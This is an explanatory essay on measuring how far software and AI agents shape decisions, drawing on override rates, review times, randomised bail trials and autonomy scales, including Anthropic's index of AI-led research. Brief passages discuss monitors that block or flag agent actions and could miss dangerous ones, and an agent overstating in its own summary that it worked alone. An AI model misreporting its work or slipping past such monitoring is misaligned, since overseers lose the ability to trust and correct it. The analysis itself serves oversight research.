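Suppose a bank's manual reads: "The system assesses each application and proposes an outcome, which an officer reviews." One coder may grade this as C, assuming a refusal waits for the officer's review. Another may grade it as D, assuming the review has a time limit. A third may choose B, reasoning that a proposal is only advice. Training would bring the grades closer together mainly by teaching the coders to make the same assumption, which might be wrong.

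A better solution is to break the grade into smaller questions and to accept "not stated" as an answer.

| Question | Can the manual settle it? |
|---|---|
| Is the output a score, a recommendation or an action? | Usually |
| What happens if no officer responds? | Yes, if the manual gives the default |
| Who sends the letter? | Usually |
| May the officer approve a loan that the software would refuse? | On paper |
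| How much does the output sway the officer? | No |
| Does the officer examine the file before signing? | No |

For the manual above, all three coders should answer "not stated" to the second question. They would then agree on what information is missing, and someone could ask the bank for it. If the bank added one sentence to the manual, "a refusal takes effect after 24 hours unless an officer objects", any careful reader would choose D.

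Too many "not stated" answers would make a scheme useless for comparing systems, so researchers should report how often coders give that answer as well as how often they agree. In the OECD's survey, 10% of the answers about autonomy and 15% of those about human involvement were blank or uncertain. Many of the other respondents may have been guessing, since the description of the credit-scoring system didn't identify who made the decision.

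## What does observation show that documents cannot?

A loan manual can't show whether officers open the files or how much the software influences their decisions. An observer can learn more by counting overrides, which takes the least work but gives the results that are easiest to misread. Other methods are timing reviews, comparing decisions from before and after the software arrived, and running a trial in which officers see the output for only some applicants.

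### A 5% override rate

A low override rate can overstate the software's influence. Suppose officers in set-up C, where the software recommends and an officer signs, decide 1,000 applications and match the recommendation in 950, an override rate of 5%. If the same officers working alone would have made the recommended decision in 800 of those cases, the software may have changed as few as 150 outcomes.

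It may have changed more. An officer who distrusts the software might approve an applicant because it recommended refusal. For every match lost this way, the software must have caused another elsewhere for the total to reach 950. The table shows the two extremes that fit the same totals.

| Applications in which officers | Nobody moves away from the software | As many as possible move away |
|---|---|---|
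| Match it either way | 800 | 750 |
| Match it only when they see the recommendation | 150 | 200 |
| Match it only when they work alone | 0 | 50 |
| Never match it | 50 | 0 |
| Outcomes changed | 150 | 250 |

The software's influence is therefore between 15% and 25%. It is exactly 15% only if a recommendation never causes an officer to choose something else. That is probably true of most officers, but it is an assumption.

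The calculation also treats every decision as a yes or no. If officers set the loan amount too, the software might change it without changing the match. And both totals have to cover the same applications, or two groups similar enough that the difference doesn't matter.

"Working alone" also needs a definition. Officers who have used the software for five years may have learned to make similar decisions without it. If the bank switched it off for a week, they might still match its output in 900 cases out of 1,000, and the software would seem to have changed as few as 50 outcomes. Officers who had never seen it might match it in only 800, which would make its effect look larger. The first comparison measures the effect of showing the output today, and the second measures the effect of having adopted the software at all.

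A bank's logs contain the 950 but not the 800, because nobody records what officers would have decided in other circumstances. Someone has to estimate the 800, but nobody has done so in some of the best-known cases.

### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, could get hardly any and had no right of appeal. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, the software calculated a profile, and the clerk could change it. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite a ministry figure from 2015 that clerks changed only 0.58% of profiles.

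Clerks knew they could change a profile, since 49.3% had done so at least once. But they had to type a justification, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. They also had little time, as the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to ask. Rare disagreement and a lack of time are both among Wagner's signs of quasi-automation, so on these facts the software came close to making the decision itself.

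But the override rate doesn't capture everything the clerks did. They had to fit people's answers into ready-made options, and the 22 options for why someone had trouble finding work didn't include homelessness. One clerk entered "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem seemed to be having no address. Because such choices affected the score, a clerk could influence the profile without overriding it. Nobody knows how often clerks did this deliberately, so the 0.58% may exaggerate the software's contribution by a little or a lot.

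Clerks also differed in how they used the profile. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), many treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Some adjusted it to suit the unemployed person's wishes. In an official evaluation, 44% of staff called the tool useless in their daily work. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on clerks' oversight into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, so the same software might well have had a different role in an office with more staff.

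None of this evidence gives the software's influence as a percentage. Clerks hadn't assigned profiles before the software arrived, so there were no unaided decisions to compare with the assisted ones.

### Seconds per claim

Review times can show that a person had no chance to consider a case. ProPublica, an American news organisation, worked with The Capitol Forum to examine internal records from the health insurer Cigna. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

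PxDx checks the treatment on a claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will cover it. Former employees said doctors signed the resulting refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

Cigna told the reporters that their work was "biased and incomplete", and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a fuller reply, Cigna described PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes and uses no algorithms or artificial intelligence. It said that the system automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that medical directors review those whose codes don't match. In a statement, Cigna (2023) added that refusals under PxDx make up less than 1% of all its claims, and that the review happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it.

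Most of these statements are compatible. The 94% refers to claims that Cigna paid and the 1.2 seconds to claims it refused. The disagreement is over whether doctors reviewed the refusals, and the timing is strong evidence here because a doctor might glance at two codes in 1.2 seconds but couldn't read a medical file. For comparison, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 allowed four minutes, 200 times as long, for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. A former medical director recalled colleagues complaining that four minutes was too short to do the job well, according to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group.

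The average review time can be short even if doctors reviewed some claims carefully. A long review time would be weaker evidence of a careful review than a short one is of a hasty review, because a file can stay open while the doctor is away. Review times also don't show how many claims Cigna would have refused without the software.

An internal presentation from 2014 comes closer to answering that, because it compares decisions with and without the system. Cigna was then paying every claim for a certain nerve test without reviewing it. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead Cigna to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year. The list would account for all of those refusals, since Cigna had been refusing none. The comparison is a forecast and covers only one test. It also suggests that the people who wrote the list made the real choice, while PxDx applied their rule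 and the doctors did little more than sign.

### Before and after in a Spanish hospital

The simplest before-and-after comparison uses overall figures, such as a bank's refusal rate in the year before it bought the software and the year after. This comparison shows only the net change. If the software leads officers to refuse 50 people they would have approved and to approve 50 they would have refused, it has changed 100 outcomes, but the refusal rate stays the same.

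A better comparison is to run the software on old cases and count how often people's decisions matched its output before they could see it. Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues did this at the University Hospital of Navarre in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025). Four general practitioners (GPs) there examine photographs of the eyes of people with diabetes and refer some patients to an ophthalmologist. Since July 2020, they have seen whether the software proposes referral before they assess the images. The study compared 19,828 patients screened before that date with 22,962 screened afterwards.

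Agreement between the GPs and the software, measured by kappa, rose from 0.20 in 2019 to 0.48 in 2023. The GPs differed widely after the software arrived, which the average does not show.

| GP | Cases | Referral proposals the GP followed | Kappa | Patients later booked for an eye examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 23% | 0.31 | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 61% | 0.66 | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 87% | 0.81 | 13.3% |
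| 4 | 428 | 29% | 0.32 | 6.1% |

All four GPs worked under the same protocol with patients from the same population. A coder who had only the protocol would give them all the same grade, even though GP 3 followed most of the referral proposals and GP 1 rejected more than three-quarters of them. The kind of proposal also mattered, since every GP, including GP 1, accepted at least 94% of the proposals not to refer.

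The software probably caused some of the rise in agreement, because the three GPs who stayed in the programme all moved towards it. GP 1's kappa had fallen to 0.05 in 2019 and was between 0.20 and 0.32 once the software was in use. But the study had no control group, and Pinto and colleagues accept that something else may have changed the GPs' behaviour.

The quality of the photographs is one possible explanation. The software proposes a referral when an image is too poor to read, and the share of such cases rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, then fell to 7% in 2023. When poor images were common, the GPs became more willing to look for disease in them, possibly because of the pandemic. By 2023 there were fewer poor images to disagree about, which could have raised kappa even if the software had not influenced any GP. The baseline is also incomplete, since about a fifth of the earlier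 cases have no grade from the software. Because GP 1 rarely agreed with the software, each year's kappa also depends partly on how many of that year's cases GP 1 handled.

The study also suggests that overrides are not necessarily a sign of good judgement. An ophthalmologist re-examined 328 cases from 2020 and 2021 in which a GP had rejected a proposal to refer, without knowing the earlier grades. The ophthalmologist agreed with the software in 306 (93%). The sample included only cases that the GP had graded as mild, so the figure may not apply to every override. Still, GP 1, who overrode the most referral proposals, also found the smallest share of patients who needed an examination.

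### Two trials with judges

A randomised trial deals with changes over time by comparing cases from the same period. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports one from Dane County, Wisconsin. Judges there decide whether an arrested person must deposit money (cash bail) to be free until trial. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool based on age and criminal history, scores the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and local rules turn the scores into a recommendation. The judge may ignore the recommendation, so the arrangement resembles set-up C.

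Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. Clerks assigned the numbers in sequence, and prosecutors couldn't see which number was coming next, so the method was close to random. The researchers analysed 1,891 cases from the first year.

Judges released 705 of 943 people without cash bail when they didn't see the tool's output, and 705 of 948 when they did. Imai and colleagues concluded that the tool had little overall impact on decisions.

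Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the same data to compare each decision with the tool's recommendation. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they could see it and 69.9% when they couldn't. The difference is 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the true effect is probably between about 2 and 10 points.

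The tool therefore influenced the judges, but in opposite directions that cancelled out. When it recommended release, showing the recommendation raised the share of people released without cash bail from 85% to 89%. When it recommended cash bail, showing the recommendation raised the share who had to pay from 43% to 52%. A before-and-after comparison of release rates would have missed both shifts. Imai and colleagues also saw hints that the tool made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, effects that could also cancel out in an overall rate.

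The 69.9%, like the 800 in the worked example, is the agreement that would have happened anyway. Someone who knew only that judges followed the tool in about three-quarters of cases could easily have thought it far more influential than it was. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the tool did not measurably change judges' error rate.

A larger trial in four Utah counties gave a similar estimate of influence in a very different court system. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases in which judges decided from written files, with no hearing and no one arguing for either side. The researchers randomised by defendant, so a judge either always or never saw the tool's output for a given person. The Utah matching rates below are calculated from the shares of cases in which the judge and the tool disagreed.

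| | Output hidden | Output shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County: released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Dane County: decision matched the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Utah: released without cash bail | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Utah: decision matched the tool | 42.3% | 48.3% |

In Utah the tool was usually more lenient than the judges, so it influenced decisions mostly in one direction, and the effect is visible in the release rate. Utah's judges overrode the tool in 52% of the cases in which they saw it, compared with 24% in Dane County. Yet the tool raised agreement by about 6 points in both places, so Utah's judges were no less influenced, at least by this measure, despite overriding it about twice as often.

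Trials can also miss some of a tool's influence. The 6 points are a net figure, so they are only a minimum for the share of decisions that changed, like the 150 in the worked example. A judge who sees the tool's output in half of all cases may also learn what it tends to recommend and apply that to the other half, which would make the two groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

### Influence with nothing to override

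In set-up B the software adds a score but recommends nothing, so there is no override rate to measure. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) studied a comparable arrangement in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, using data from 2013 and 2014. An algorithm predicted how long each of 3,183 job seekers would stay unemployed. The 86 caseworkers first recorded their own forecasts and then saw the algorithm's prediction for a random half of their cases. On average, the caseworkers expected about 140 days of unemployment and the algorithm predicted about 156.

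The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment. The predictions instead made caseworkers more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month for people predicted to be unemployed only briefly, and those people left unemployment sooner.

When caseworkers saw no prediction, they made no extra effort for people they themselves expected to find work quickly, which suggests that they did not simply prefer easy cases. Arni and Körtner suggest that the prediction gave supervisors a benchmark, so a long spell of unemployment after an optimistic prediction would look like the caseworker's failure. Whatever the reason, the algorithm changed what happened to people without proposing any action. A document could accurately have described the predictions as a second opinion, but a coder who read it could not have foreseen this result.

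The Fribourg design also suggests an easy way to measure influence in C. A bank could ask officers to enter a provisional decision, show them the recommendation, and then record the final decision. With both decisions for each applicant, it could count every change of mind in either direction, which a trial with two separate groups can't do. But officers may stick to an answer once they have given it, or read the file more carefully because they have to commit themselves. Either effect would make the software look less influential than it is in ordinary work.

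### Access and cost

| Method | What it can establish | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often final decisions depart from the output | Logs of outputs and decisions; a few hours' work |
| Time per case | That some reviews were too short to be real | Logs of when staff opened and closed files |
| Interviews and watching staff work | How people steer or work around the software | Weeks of a researcher's time, and staff who will talk openly |
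| Before and after, with the software run on old cases | How far agreement changed once the software arrived | Years of old files and a working copy of the software |
| Provisional decision, then final decision | Which individual decisions changed | A change to the software and extra time on every case |
| Output hidden at random | The average effect of showing the output | Management's consent and, for small effects, thousands of cases |

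The size of a trial depends on the size of the effect to be detected. In the worked example, the recommendation raises agreement from 80% to 95%. About 75 applications with the recommendation and 75 without it would give a bank an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Detecting an effect like the one in Dane County with the same probability would take about 1,000 of each, roughly the number in that trial. A bank that handles 200 applications a day could finish the small trial in a day and the large one in two weeks. The main drawback is that officers have to decide half of the applications without the software, which takes longer and may lead to worse loans if the software is good.

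Hiding the output would change nothing in set-up E, because no officer looks at it. To measure the software's influence there, the bank would have to pay officers to decide a sample of applications unaided and compare their decisions with the software's.

An outside coder can rarely use any of these methods without help. Poland's labour ministry refused to disclose its profiling algorithm until a court ruled against it in 2016, the Cigna timings came from internal company records, and the Wisconsin trial depended on court staff who calculated scores for every case. A regulator that can demand logs could work out a bank's override rate and review times itself. But to learn how often officers who agreed with the algorithm would have made the same decision without it, the regulator would need the bank to run a trial or record officers' provisional decisions.

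## How are AI agents and AI-led work graded?

Each of the five loan set-ups ends in one choice, to lend or to refuse, but an AI agent may make dozens of choices in a single job. Suppose an officer asks an agent to handle an applicant with an irregular income. The agent decides which bank statements to request, accepts an employer's email as genuine, averages the applicant's income over 12 months instead of three, and recommends refusal. The officer agrees, and the agent sends the refusal letter.

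If the agent made 40 choices, the officer approved only one of them, the refusal. A coder who grades the refusal puts the agent at level 5 on the one-line list of 2000, because it waited for approval, while a coder who grades the choice of averaging period puts it at level 7 or above, because nobody had a chance to stop that choice, which may have led to the refusal. Sheridan and Verplank meant their levels for a single step, so a coder could grade all 40. But that is a lot of work for one application, and the agent might take 40 different steps with the next applicant.

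The officer's role also changes during the job. The officer sets the task, may answer a question halfway through about whether parental leave counts as employment, and signs at the end. In a study by Shome and colleagues, described in Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026), participants were unsure of their own role while working with an agent, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. Lassiter and Bent also point out that "agent" has no standard definition. OpenAI's definition stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that a language model directs its own process and use of tools.

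### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades the user's role rather than individual decisions. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Each of its five levels requires the agent to have specific controls.

| Level and user's role | Who does what | Required controls |
|---|---|---|
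| 1. Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on demand | The user manages the plan, and invokes the agent or approves its actions |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan, delegate and carry out tasks | Either can hand control to the other, and both see a shared record of progress |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | The user can give detailed feedback, not just a yes or no |
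| 4. Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, reaches a risky step or needs approval | The agent asks before consequential actions, and the user can set the conditions for asking |
| 5. Observer | The agent plans and does everything; the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch |

The developer chooses an agent's level, and the agent's capability doesn't determine it. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined agent that uses the same model and tools at every level to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 2, the agent reads reports while the user analyses the data. At level 3, it may ask what the user wants from the final report. At level 4, it picks a bullet-point format and asks only for confirmation. At level 5, it delivers a finished report, and the user can't redirect it along the way.

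Someone grading an agent can look for the controls each level requires, such as a takeover button or an approval prompt. But approval can feature at both level 1 and level 4, so the grader also has to find out who made the plan. Feng and colleagues graded real products based on public releases and demonstrations, putting the coding agent Devin at level 4 and GitHub's coding agent at level 3. They didn't test whether other graders would agree.

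The scheme has no level for a veto window. A level 4 agent waits for approval, while the user of a level 5 agent can only shut the agent down. The officer in set-up D can stop one refusal and let the others proceed, which is more control than level 5 offers and less than level 4 requires.

A low level doesn't guarantee that a person is involved. Feng and colleagues count whoever issues the initial request as the user, and that can be another AI agent. An agent that checks payslips and keeps consulting the agent that requested the check could be at level 3 without any officer seeing the application. A coder applying a legal test of human involvement would have to trace the requests back to a person.

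The level also doesn't show how carefully the user does the job. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and rubber-stamp what the agent proposes, but the agent stays at level 4 when they do. They also compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that can do so only with a simple approval from its user. The two are about equally risky if the user readily approves.

Cihon and colleagues assessed agents' levels by reading their source code, which takes few resources but doesn't show how an agent and its user interact. Feng and colleagues therefore propose an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is at level 5. Otherwise a standby user joins in, at first only approving or rejecting actions and then, in later rounds, giving advice and more hands-on help. The kind of help the agent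 needed to reach the threshold determines its level.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose an agent completes 80% of the tasks alone and 92% with a user who approves actions. It is at level 5 if the threshold is 75% and at level 4 if it is 90%. Harder tasks could lower the same agent to level 3. The test therefore measures both capability and autonomy, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate. An incompetent agent that never lets anyone intervene has a level 5 design but might not pass the test at any level.

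They also suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it behaves, and that body would run private tests. Changing the tools or the environment could invalidate the certificate. The idea is sensible, but products that change every few weeks would need a lot of retesting.

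### Who holds the decision rights

*Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* arranges its 20 types of authority on a scale with two halves, ten for a human decision-maker and ten for an AI. The scale covers one of the eight dimensions the paper uses to describe a task.

On this scale, either a human or an AI can make a decision subject to the other's approval or veto. Older scales leave out the case where an AI checks a human's decision, because they are based on the assumption that a machine is helping with or taking over a person's work. A bank officer might hold the decision rights over a loan, for example, while fraud-detection software can veto the officer's approval by blocking the payment.

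The order of the levels is less convincing. When a human decides, an AI that offers many options is at augmentation level 10 and one that offers a single option is at level 8, yet the scale labels the first "low-level decision support" and the second "high-level decision support". A coder who goes by the numbers will therefore conclude that a list of options contributes more than a single recommendation, which is the opposite of what the labels and the list from 2000 suggest.

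Another of the eight dimensions, useful for long tasks, is whether the recipient of the work needs to check the output, the process behind it, or both. One of the paper's examples is code for an economic model, which may run without errors even though its assumptions are wrong. The loan agent's 12-month average is a similar case. An officer would have no reason to question the income figure after checking only the recommendation, but might notice the choice of period by checking the process.

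### Epoch AI's levels for research work

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, grades work instead of products. It lists over sixty tasks at leading AI companies, such as watching training runs for problems, and rates how far current AI automated each one. Epoch AI wanted to know how much of AI research and development (R&D) is done by AI. It made its own list because O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and their tasks, describes research too broadly to help.

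| Level | Name | AI's part and the human's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close human direction; the human makes the calls and joins the pieces together |
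| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the outputs |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". One reason is that the levels combine how much AI does, how closely a person directs it and how much the person checks. Suppose a researcher makes a one-line request, an agent writes and runs an experiment, and the researcher then reviews every line. This looks like level 4 because of the short request, but the review is closer to level 2.

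The table below grades the five loan set-ups under the three schemes, treating the officer as the user and the loan decision as the task.

| Set-up | Feng and colleagues | Task tensor | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: officer decides unaided | No agent to grade | Human decides with no AI assistance | 0 |
| B: software adds a credit score | 1 | Human decides, but no level describes a score | 1 or 2 |
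| C: software recommends, officer signs | 4 | Human decides with one AI option, or AI decides with human approval | 3 or 4 |
| D: refusal takes effect after 24 hours | Between 4 and 5 | AI decides and human can veto | 4 or 5 |
| E: software refuses and sends the letter | 5, if the bank has an off switch | AI decides; the level depends on whether staff hear about it | 5 |

C's place in the tensor again depends on whether a signature counts as a decision. D's grade on Epoch AI's scale can vary between applicants, because the officer is supervising if they review the refusal but has no involvement if they never open the file.

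### Anthropic's index of research automation

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, applied Epoch AI's levels to its own staff's work in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies measure three things: how much of their AI R&D is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents' actions, and how they allocate computing power. The index of research automation measures the first, using Epoch AI's levels renamed AL0 to AL5.

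*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories of varying breadth, 378 of them at the finest level of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out these tasks and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

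Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at "collaborates" or above and none was fully autonomous, which leaves more than 64% on which Claude collaborated without leading.

A percentage of "work" depends on how the tasks are weighted. If each of the 378 narrow categories counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. Weighting by staff hours, or by the computing power each task commits, could give a very different figure. Deciding which model to train next may take a few people an afternoon, but it commits far more of the company's resources than a month of code cleanup.

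The share of tasks that Claude led has risen a lot since February, but a share above a threshold can rise sharply even when the underlying grades change only a little. If a quarter of the tasks rose from AL3 to AL4 and nothing else changed, that share would go from zero to 25%, while the average level would rise by only 0.25. Still, those tasks would have moved from close human direction to supervision, which is a large change for a quarter of a company's research in six months.

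What "supervises" means in practice is less clear. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Many employees must therefore skim, sample or rely on monitoring tools. A task stays at AL4 whether its supervisor reads all the output or a tenth of it, so the absence of AL5 tasks doesn't show that people check the work closely.

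Software does much of the wider monitoring too. According to IT之家, one system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to human reviewers. A low blocking rate, like a low override rate, could mean that the agents seldom do anything dangerous or that the monitor misses it when they do.

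### A developer grading its own work

Anthropic can read work records that outsiders can't see, which gives it an advantage over someone grading from a published summary. If it applies the same method every few months, it can also show whether the level of automation is rising or falling, even if each figure is somewhat too high or too low.

Grading by a model can't by itself establish that the levels are right. Using separate Claude models for research and grading prevents one model from judging evidence it collected, but the two may well overlook the same things. IT之家 describes no step in which people grade some of the same tasks for comparison. Such a comparison could show how often the judge disagreed with a person who knew the work, and whether it graded higher or lower.

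Anthropic's incentives are also mixed, whereas employers that classify their own hiring tools have an obvious reason to choose low grades. For Anthropic, a high figure advertises what Claude can do and supports its chief executive Dario Amodei's call for AI companies to coordinate a slower pace, but it could also attract stricter regulation. We can't tell from these incentives which way any bias would run.

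Asking staff has its own problems. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that a survey of how staff used the company's models was little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. Its earlier research had found that people struggle to answer questions of this kind accurately. Human grades would therefore be a useful comparison for the index, but they might not be correct.

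Outside evaluators may be unable to publish the evidence behind their grades. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access and the right to disclose that material was redacted. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have a second opinion but can't regrade the evidence themselves. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and have them monitor measures such as the index. This would help most if the evaluators could publish their own grades alongside Claude's.

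METR was also assessing how much AI speeds up research, which a level of automation doesn't measure. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take a quarter of all research time and now take none. Research would go a third faster (1 / 0.75 = 1.33) if Claude didn't help with the other tasks. The gain would be smaller if people used some of the freed time to read Claude's output.

### Planning and execution in coding sessions

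An early Anthropic report on how the public uses Claude broadly divided that use into augmentation, in which Claude collaborates with a person, and automation, in which Claude performs the task directly. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 57% of use was augmentation and 43% was automation in February 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the distinction between delegating a task and working on it together "subtle", and it became harder to apply as use changed. By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) was reporting that Claude sessions increasingly consisted of long agent tasks and that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people were using AI.

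Another study by Anthropic that month, of about 400,000 coding sessions, separates planning decisions, about what to do, from execution decisions, about how to do it. People made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. This is more informative than a single grade, just as a profile of four functions is more informative than their average.

A model read each session's transcript and labeled the session with whichever of nine modes of work best described its purpose. About 26% of sessions were for fixing code, 25% for writing it and 5% for testing and orchestrating it. Operating software made up 17%, planning or exploring 14%, and producing analysis or prose 13%. A session labeled "fixing" may begin with a long discussion of what to fix, so the 14% is not the share of decisions that were about planning.

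Anthropic checked these labels against telemetry, data that the software records automatically, such as whether a session added any lines of code. Telemetry is a good independent check on the mode of work, since something is wrong if a model labels a session "writing" and no code changed. But it can't show whose idea a change was, so it is a much weaker check on who made the decisions.

Coders could also disagree about what counts as a planning decision. If a developer asks Claude what to do next and accepts the first suggestion, Claude proposed the plan but the developer adopted it. The signature in set-up C raises the same problem. The number of execution decisions is just as uncertain, because a coder can count a new function as one decision or as 30.

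Execution decisions can also be important. Suppose a bank's developer asks Claude to add an income check to the loan application form, and Claude writes code that averages income over 12 months. Someone classifying these decisions could reasonably count the check as planning and the averaging period as execution. But the averaging period matters more to an applicant who has just returned from parental leave, because the average may include months of lower pay.

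### Language models as coders

Models can grade far more material than people can, which largely solves the labour problem of grading at scale. At ten minutes each, grading 15,000 tasks would take one person 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. At five minutes each, 400,000 coding sessions would take about 20 years. A model can finish either job quickly and repeat it the next month.

Grading more tasks doesn't necessarily make the measured share of AI-led work more accurate. Suppose Claude leads 20 of every 100 tasks and collaborates on the other 80, and the judge misclassifies 10% of each group. The judge would correctly label 18 tasks as Claude-led and wrongly add 8 collaborative ones, giving a share of 26% instead of 20%. The same error rate in both groups can therefore inflate the smaller one, and grading a million tasks instead of 100 would still give 26%. These error rates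 are invented, so the example isn't an estimate of the true figure at Anthropic.

Anyone who knows the error rates can correct the total:

true share = (reported share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

In the example, this is (0.26 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.10), or 0.20. To estimate the error rates, people have to grade a random sample from each group. With 400 tasks in a group, an error rate of about 10% would be accurate to within roughly three percentage points, and the grading would take one person about 67 hours. The estimate assumes that the human grades are right, but people who apply these schemes often disagree.

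When human coders disagree, readers can see that a definition is unclear. One coder may think that skimming the output counts as supervision, while another requires a full review. A single model tends to apply one reading to every task, so if it misreads "supervises", the error affects all the grades and no disagreement reveals it. Running the same model again mostly tests whether its grades are consistent. Comparing models from different developers would be a better test, although they may have learned similar habits from similar text.

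The evidence can also mislead every coder in the same direction. Agents leave detailed logs of what they did, but two researchers who settle on an experiment over lunch may leave no record. A judge that sees only the records could credit Claude with too much of the work. It could also credit Claude with too little if employees paste in Claude's suggestions without saying so. If an agent wrote the summary of its own work, the judge might accept its claim to have finished the task alone, even though a person had to rescue the work halfway through.

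Changing the judge can distort a trend. If a newer model grades August's work more generously than an older model graded February's, automation will appear to have risen even if nothing else has changed. To rule this out, the company can have the new model regrade a sample of the February evidence. The list of tasks can also become outdated. Epoch AI notes that some tasks, such as writing a memo of key findings, may become unnecessary if AI systems share information in other ways. A company using a fixed list would then keep grading a task that no longer matters, and might miss new work that agents do for each other.

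Some measures don't require judges. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for research automation and its effects, including the capital share of R&D spending, which is roughly the part spent on things like computers instead of staff. An accountant can calculate this share without deciding what "leads" means. But it would also rise if computers became more expensive, and it can't show whether a person or an agent chose the next experiment.
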